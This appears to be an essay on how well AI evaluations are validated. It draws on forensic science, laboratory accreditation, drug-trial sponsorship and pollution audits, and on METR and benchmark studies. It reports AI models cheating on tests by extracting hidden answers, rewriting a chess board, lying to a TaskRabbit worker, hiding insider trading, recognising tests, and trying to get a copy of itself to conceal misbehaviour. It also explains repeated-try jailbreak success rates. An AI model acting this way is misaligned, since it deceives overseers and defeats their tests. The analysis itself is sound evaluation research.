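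In a later study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 deliberately difficult comparisons. The estimated false-match rate was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and about four in five examiners made no false matches or false exclusions. But *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* points out that researchers know little about how much similarity examiners require before declaring a match in casework. If they require less than they do in a study, they will make more false matches than the study suggests.

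Forensic examiners also try harder to avoid false matches than missed matches. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a palm-print study in which the false-match rate was 0.7%, while examiners wrongly excluded the true source 9.5% of the time. That makes sense when a false match can send someone to prison. In an AI safety test, missing a real hazard is usually more dangerous than raising a false alarm, so a validation study would need to measure misses with particular care.

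### The profession's objections

Prosecutors stood to lose a lot of evidence if courts followed PCAST's report. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, read it as advice to keep five kinds of evidence out of federal courts, including firearms, footwear and hair comparison. PCAST (2017) collected 26 written responses and then replied to its critics in an addendum.

The Justice Department had said the report ignored "numerous published research studies" that met its criteria. PCAST asked for them and reviewed more than 400 papers that the respondents cited, most of which it had already seen. In December 2016 the department told PCAST it had no further studies to offer.

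Many forensic organisations thought other things could establish validity, such as examiners' training and experience, or research showing that no two fingerprints are alike. PCAST replied that even if two objects differ, an examiner may not be able to tell them apart. One group of fingerprint specialists compared its field to medicine, where doctors often act on judgement without firm evidence. PCAST rejected the comparison because a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas the law requires an expert witness to use reliable methods. The same objection applies to AI, since the people whom a released model might harm have not agreed to rely on a developer's judgement.

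The same specialists worried that a rush of black-box studies would use up money for research on how examiners reach their decisions, which could eventually replace personal judgement with objective measurement. PCAST largely agreed, at least for methods whose error rates researchers had already measured. But it would not accept testimony based on untested methods in the meantime.

Firearms examiners defended the older study designs by arguing that real work often starts with sorting a pile of cartridge cases. PCAST replied that a study has to test the claim examiners make in court, which is that a bullet came from a specific gun.

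Computer programs need this kind of testing too. In a New York murder case, two programs for analysing mixed DNA gave different answers about whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA. Mark Perlin, who developed one of them, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because his mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST accepted the mathematics but pointed out that the program also relied on assumptions about DNA samples that could be wrong. It considered such programs validated for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest contributed at least 20% of the DNA, whereas the disputed trace was about 1%.

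### What US courts ask

For much of the twentieth century, US courts followed *Frye*, a 1923 decision that rejected an early lie detector because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the reliability of scientific testimony themselves. PCAST lists the five factors that the Court suggested they consider:

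- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control its use
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it

General acceptance is still on the list, but it no longer decides the matter. That is an improvement, because practitioners can agree with each other and still be wrong. PCAST remarked that bitemark examiners' defence of their own method "means little".

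The federal rule on expert testimony now requires both reliable methods and their reliable application to the facts, which correspond to PCAST's two kinds of validity. More than half of the states have similar rules. Judges still decide what to admit, and they may admit evidence that scientists consider weak. If a developer went to court over a blocked release, as Apollo Research imagined, an evaluator testifying in federal court could expect questions about whether the method was reliable and reliably applied. Questions about its error rate would probably be the hardest to answer.

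### What accreditation adds

Testing laboratories have made much of this routine. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors from an accreditation body examine its work and approve the laboratory for a specific list of tests.

The standard requires the laboratory to use suitable methods. Before using a published standard method, the laboratory must verify that it can perform the method properly. If it develops its own method or uses a standard one outside its intended scope, it must validate the method as thoroughly as the application requires.

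The laboratory must also evaluate its measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value probably lies. A reading of 9 micrograms of lead per litre, give or take 2, does not show that the water is below a limit of 10. The same caution applies to AI scores near a danger threshold.

Finally, the laboratory must compare its performance with that of other laboratories where it can. It often does this through proficiency tests, in which an outside organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and checks their answers.

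Accreditation gives a client good reason to think that a laboratory is competent at the listed tests. It doesn't cover other tests or guarantee any single result. It also doesn't show that an outsider validated the method, since a laboratory may validate its own. And even an accurate result won't help a client who asked for the wrong test, such as a lead test when the water contains arsenic.

PCAST said that accreditation and proficiency testing cannot replace evidence that a method works, and noted that pseudoscientific disciplines have such practices too. Proficiency tests can also be too easy. The president of a leading US testing firm told a federal commission in 2015 that "easy tests are favored by the community". People also behave differently when they know they are being tested, so PCAST wanted laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework, as a forensic centre in Houston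 had begun to do. AI testers face the same problem when models recognise a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme for AI auditors, which would have the same limits.

### Good Laboratory Practice and the bisphenol A dispute

The critics of forensic science wanted more research behind routine results, while critics of chemical regulation have complained that regulators trusted routine industry studies more than published academic research.

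Many of those industry studies follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules for conducting and documenting safety studies. US regulators introduced GLP in the late 1970s, after investigators found fraudulent work at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory. A GLP study needs a written plan, a responsible study director, independent quality checks and archived raw data, so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. The rules make fraud and sloppiness harder to hide, but they do not ensure that a study tests for the right kind of harm.

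In 1997 Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, scientists at the chemical company BASF, proposed a way to score the reliability of toxicity studies. A study is rated reliable without restriction (1), reliable with restrictions (2), not reliable (3) or not assignable (4), usually because it gives too little detail. The top score goes mainly to studies that follow an accepted test guideline, preferably under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), so an academic team that invents a more sensitive test may find it hard to earn a 1. The scoring system became common in European chemical regulation.

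This mattered a great deal for bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and food-can linings, which can mimic the hormone oestrogen. By the late 2000s, many academic laboratories had reported effects in animals at low doses. But US and European food regulators gave great weight to two large, industry-funded GLP studies in rats and mice, led by the toxicologist Rochelle Tyl, which found no such effects.

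In 2009 Myers, vom Saal and colleagues argued in the journal *Environmental Health Perspectives* that GLP was no reason to prefer those studies. They said the studies used old and insensitive measures, and the rat study used a strain that responds weakly to oestrogen. Tyl replied in the same journal that many of the academic studies used small groups of animals, tested only one or two doses, or injected a chemical that people mostly swallow. Her studies used large groups, a wide range of doses and an oral route, and followed guidelines written for regulatory decisions.

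US agencies then tried to settle the matter with a joint project, CLARITY-BPA, in which a government laboratory ran a GLP study in rats and academic groups examined animals or tissue from the same programme. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration said the main study supported the safety of authorised uses, while several academic groups reported effects at the lowest dose. By contrast, Europe's food safety regulator cut its tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000 in 2023, based on research on immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute disputed the reasoning and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the European one.

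Tyl fairly criticized weak academic studies, since peer review does not make up for a small experiment. But GLP mostly supports validity as applied, because it shows that a laboratory did what it claims to have done. Regulators went further and treated a clean GLP record as evidence that the test could detect subtle hormonal effects. A developer could make the same mistake by carefully documenting a test that is too weak to reveal a dangerous capability.

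A reader of any applied result can ask whether someone other than the method's user has validated the method for that use. Evidence supported using the DNA programs on some mixtures but not on a 1% trace. The fingerprint studies tested the right task, but police bodies ran them, so the error rates deserve some caution. OpenAI's three new tests of biological design still lack that kind of validation.

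## How well AI capability tests have been validated

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid because researchers had measured how often examiners made errors on prints whose source was known. Few AI capability tests have a comparable study. Researchers rarely have a model whose true abilities they already know, so they have nothing to check the scores against. They can still check the steps that lead from a model's answers to a claim about its abilities. Several groups have done this since 2025, and they have mostly found weaknesses.

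### What benchmarks measure

Most capability tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school mathematics word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one. The score is supposed to reflect multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the degree to which it does is called its construct validity. A model that had memorised the answers could get a high score without reasoning.

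In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark developers deal with this problem. They used a keyword search and AI screening to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522, which 29 experts then reviewed. The reviewers kept 445 papers, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
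|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Without an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores two points above another is better or scored higher by chance. The figure for construct validity is also less encouraging than it looks, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design came closer to what users want.

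More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

The percentages are rough, because when two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers conference papers up to 2024, whereas many of the tests in a system card are the developer's own. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra did better on human baselines than two-thirds of these papers.

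### Errors in the marking

A benchmark can contain suitable tasks and still score the answers wrongly. SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, has 500 software problems and uses automatic tests to check whether a model's code works. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged.

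The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, so they rejected working code.

OpenAI deliberately looked at the problems its model found hard, so its findings don't show that most of the benchmark is broken. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set, but they matter most for the strongest models. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and readers would wrongly conclude that it still had much room to improve. In a test of a dangerous capability, the same fault would make a model seem safer than it is.

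Other researchers designed the replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as an improvement, but according to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited it and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

### When attack success rates are comparable

People who test safeguards often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they got a model to comply with. They usually use jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt or to a model's settings that help get past its refusals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

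Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an established rival on 31%. For each request, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses with their own method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, but they generated only one response with the rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

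More tries can greatly raise the chance of at least one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries produce at least one success about 98% of the time. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% on the same model, but that study used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

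A single-try success rate is useful for assessing the risk from careless users, and a best-of-many rate is useful for assessing the risk from a determined attacker. But if a developer reports a 1% success rate without giving the number of tries, almost any patient person might be able to defeat the safeguard.

Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison. The judge is often another language model, which decides whether each response really was harmful. Suppose that *a* is the true success rate. The expected measured rate is then:

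measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second system, the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it. This can happen in practice. One group of researchers found that their judges often misclassified a harmless way of responding, peculiar to Claude 2.1, as compliance.

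Some requests labeled harmful in these tests aren't harmful. One widely used set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found only one whose answer would clearly violate it. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving well.

### Ten attempts at a cyber range

Agentic tests are slow and expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. The UK AI Security Institute uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into step by step. One model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later saved version of that model completed it in 6 of 10.

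The success rate appears to double, but the exact 95% confidence intervals for the two results overlap a great deal. These intervals, which are roughly the ranges of true success rates that fit the data, run from about 7% to 65% for the first result and from about 26% to 88% for the second.

Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.37 for the difference between the two results. This means that if the versions were equally good, chance alone would split the 9 successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, though it may well be. The testers would need more than 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

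Both versions can clearly complete the range, though, and for many safety decisions that is the more important fact.

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%, just as a forensic study that finds no errors does not establish an error rate of zero. Testers would need 59 consecutive failures to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. A developer that wanted to treat a model as incapable after ten failures would need another reason, such as evidence that the model never got past the first few steps.

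These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent, and they apply only to this one range. More attempts on the same network would narrow the interval, but testers need more networks to find out how the model would do on a different one.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a good case to study in detail because METR has published both its method and much of its own criticism of that method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original version.

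METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

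*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

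Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's time horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. These imply a *β* of about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow. On that curve, the model would complete about 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do any task that takes people less than 12 hours, or that it works for 12 hours itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

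METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that success is uneven even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How stable the measure is

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. METR (2026) then examined how much other reasonable choices would have changed the results.

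| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12.0 to 7.2 hours |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Most of these changes lower the figure, so the published horizons of the strongest models are probably somewhat too high. METR found that the results generally stayed within its published confidence intervals, but that is partly because the intervals are so wide. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to more than 60 hours. METR's David Rein has called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

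METR's 50% horizon can fall when a model's performance improves, so it should be interpreted carefully. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR, as a check, altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and extended it at the long end, where there was little data to constrain it.

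METR considers its selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. It has only about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

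The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its testers take a time within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but some tasks have only one attempt or none.

### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

By mid-2026 the strongest models had reached the end of METR's scale, and METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

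METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote that it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

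More data would not settle which figure is right, because each rule measures something slightly different. Counting a cheat as a failure measures how often the model completed tasks within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success mixes software engineering with skill at exploiting a test. That skill could matter a great deal to a cybersecurity evaluator, but the horizon isn't supposed to measure it. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful to METR.

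METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may be reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks address one weakness of the June measurement, but they do not by themselves address cheating.

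Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From test tasks to real work

People cite time horizons mainly because they want to know what AI can do outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance about AI's larger effects, because the tasks are too contrived and the sample of human testers is too small and biased. METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that agents do considerably worse when people judge their output as a whole.

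Figures from inside AI companies now offer a partial check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore still failed to complete just over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, whereas METR's update estimates that agents succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person about a week.

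Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees a larger gap at 80% reliability. He puts the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times longer. (He reached those projections through a separate index of AI capability, so he was not comparing the companies' data with horizons that METR had measured directly.)

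Part of the gap comes from whose hours are counted. METR's testers are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. At that rate, a 40-hour METR task would take the expert four hours, which is close to OpenAI's figures if those assume a researcher who knows the work. So the two sources may roughly agree at 50% reliability. Their disagreement at 80% is harder to explain, and it matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

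Witkin's verdict seems too harsh in light of these figures, since the share of real work that agents complete has also risen quickly. The time horizon probably shows the direction of progress on software tasks fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how long a task someone can safely hand over.

### The critique of scheming research

Tests of what a model tends to do have been validated even less than tests of what it can do. Much of the debate is about "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the model's developers or users didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

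Attempts to teach chimps sign language seemed to go well until the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of every session with his own chimp, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming has similar faults, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation.

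OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes how the model lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get help with a test meant to block bots. People who repeat this well-known story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

The lack of controls is a more serious problem. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also give it a conflicting instruction, such as to shut itself down. If the model sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction, it may be avoiding shutdown in particular, or it may just handle contradictory instructions inconsistently. A model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better might waver in the same way. Researchers would need to run both versions to find out which explanation is right.

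In one study, a model acting as a stock trader used an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers offered the case as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how often such behaviour would occur in practice. That caveat is a fair defence, but the study still doesn't show how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use, and readers who cite such studies often leave the caveat out.

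Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept some of the findings. For example, they think the evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But they object that the same study counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, when those could have been bad moves.

Newer evidence answers part of the objection to contrived scenarios. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes incidents that OpenAI passed on, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI found relevant incidents by monitoring its own internal use of the model, so not all of them depended on a scenario a researcher had written to provoke them. The report gives no figures for how often the incidents happened.

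### When a model recognises a test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would in ordinary use. If the model can distinguish the test from ordinary use and responds differently, the test is not a fair sample of its behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary situations but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only about 0.2% of them, a tenth of the real rate. Running 100,000 tests would make their estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Confidence intervals wouldn't reveal it either, because they account only for random sampling error.

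If a model recognizes that it is taking a capability test, that does little to weaken the evidence from a success achieved without cheating, but it makes a failure even weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. Researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform when told to, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that this may show only that models follow instructions.

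Summerfield and colleagues also criticise *Language models often know when they are being evaluated*, which showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each one came from a test. The models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is different from knowing that one is being tested oneself. They are right about the word "know", but the threat to validity remains, because a model can respond differently to the typical features of a test without self-awareness, just as a spam filter can treat two emails differently. The study doesn't establish whether models do behave differently in tests. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

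METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about its test environment, but found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because those models might be safer or might only have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a test before release can't tell which is true, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

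## Independence: who pays, who grants access and who sets the question

Outside evaluators can examine a developer's internal systems only if the developer gives them access. The developer may also pay for their work, suggest what they should test and hope to hire them later. All of this gives the developer some influence over the result, which can affect even honest evaluators, though it doesn't mean the result is wrong.

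### How influence reaches an honest evaluator

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether a model could help a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure. She'll face many choices with no clearly right answer, such as how to count refusals, how long to keep improving her prompts and how strongly to word her conclusion. Because the developer is paying her, she may settle most of them in its favour without noticing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

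*Access* limits what even an evaluator with perfect judgement can find. Five days of testing a model that refuses most biology questions will probably reveal less than a month with a version that answers them. Developers also take part in outside testing voluntarily, so evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to the next model, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

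The *choice of question* is harder to spot in a finished report. If the developer asks only whether the model can correct errors in published protocols, the evaluator may answer accurately and never learn that the model gives excellent advice on obtaining materials. Readers may then think the assessment covers more than it does, even though nobody biased the measurement.

*Staff movement* has benefits as well as risks. Assessors who used to work for a developer know where to look for problems, but they may also share its view of which risks are serious, still own its shares, or be judging friends' work.

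*Hope of future work* can bias even an evaluator who charges nothing. An evaluator paid a flat fee earns no more from the current assessment if the result is favorable, but she may still want the developer to choose her again.

Bias can come from sources other than developers, and it can make models look more dangerous as well as safer. Leicht writes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many well-known evaluators share funders with the policy groups that call for more evaluation, and that frightening findings about a model's abilities attract press attention. Developers may welcome those findings too, since a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful.

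### Sponsorship in medical research

The largest body of evidence on payment comes from medicine. Companies that make drugs and medical devices often pay for trials of their own products, and most published reports declare who paid. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Cochrane, 2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

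| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

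A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 in every 100 studies without industry sponsorship had favourable results, about 76 in every 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

Lundh and colleagues looked for weak methods that might explain the difference and found none. Industry-sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients, following them up or reporting all the outcomes, and they were better at blinding (keeping people in the study from knowing who got which treatment). The team concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checklists don't detect.

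The choice of question could explain much of this. A company can compare its drug with a placebo, or with too low a dose of a rival drug, and then run the trial flawlessly. TranspariMED (2017) lists the framing of questions among the routes of influence that Lundh and colleagues described, along with selective reporting. (TranspariMED also states that company-run studies routinely show fewer harms, but the review doesn't support that, because the interval for harms includes large differences in either direction.)

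However, sponsors were not randomly assigned to studies. Companies may pay mostly for trials of products that already look promising, so some of the difference may come from better products. That explanation works less well for the last row of the table, because a better drug would not make investigators more likely to draw conclusions that their own results don't support.

The effect also varies between fields. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. By contrast, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six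 did not.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports no significant link in 67 trials of supplements in infant formula. But only 11 of those trials had declared funding from outside the industry. Seven of the 11 had positive conclusions, compared with 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials, so a review of this size could easily have missed a real difference.

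Even when readers know who paid, they may not know what the sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Of the 95 that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper. A company that only supplies the drug has much less chance to influence a result than one that analyses the data.

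### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. State rules require heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, whom the plants choose and pay themselves. The auditor measures a plant's emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator.

The system already had formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit would cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

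All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the two-year trial. Duflo and colleagues used a random draw to move about half of them (233, according to 3ie, which helped fund the work) to a new system with four parts:

- each plant had to use an auditor chosen at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit
- an independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings on unannounced visits
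- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by those visits

The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the agencies also checked a random sample of these plants and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, often only just below it. Such false reports were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common under the new system.

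Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to get more truthful reports. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

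*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites this trial as evidence that independent third-party audits are more truthful. The trial supports that claim if "independent" refers to how auditors get their work and pay. But the plants under the old system also had third-party auditors, and nearly three in ten of those audits contained a false pass.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Much of what they found was outright misreporting, which is easier to catch than an honest evaluator's bias in judgment calls.

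Another advantage was that the agencies could return to the same plant within weeks and measure the same pollutants. For AI, a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. This would expose false or careless scores, but not a flaw in the test itself.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. The tokens are valuable because long tests use a lot of computing, but they are more like the pills supplied for a drug trial than a fee. METR depends on developers mainly for access.

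METR described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It ran the tests under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a closer commercial relationship with Anthropic, which it will assess. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing the use of evaluators who work inside a developer and have other significant business with it. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a clear reason to keep the relationship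 friendly.

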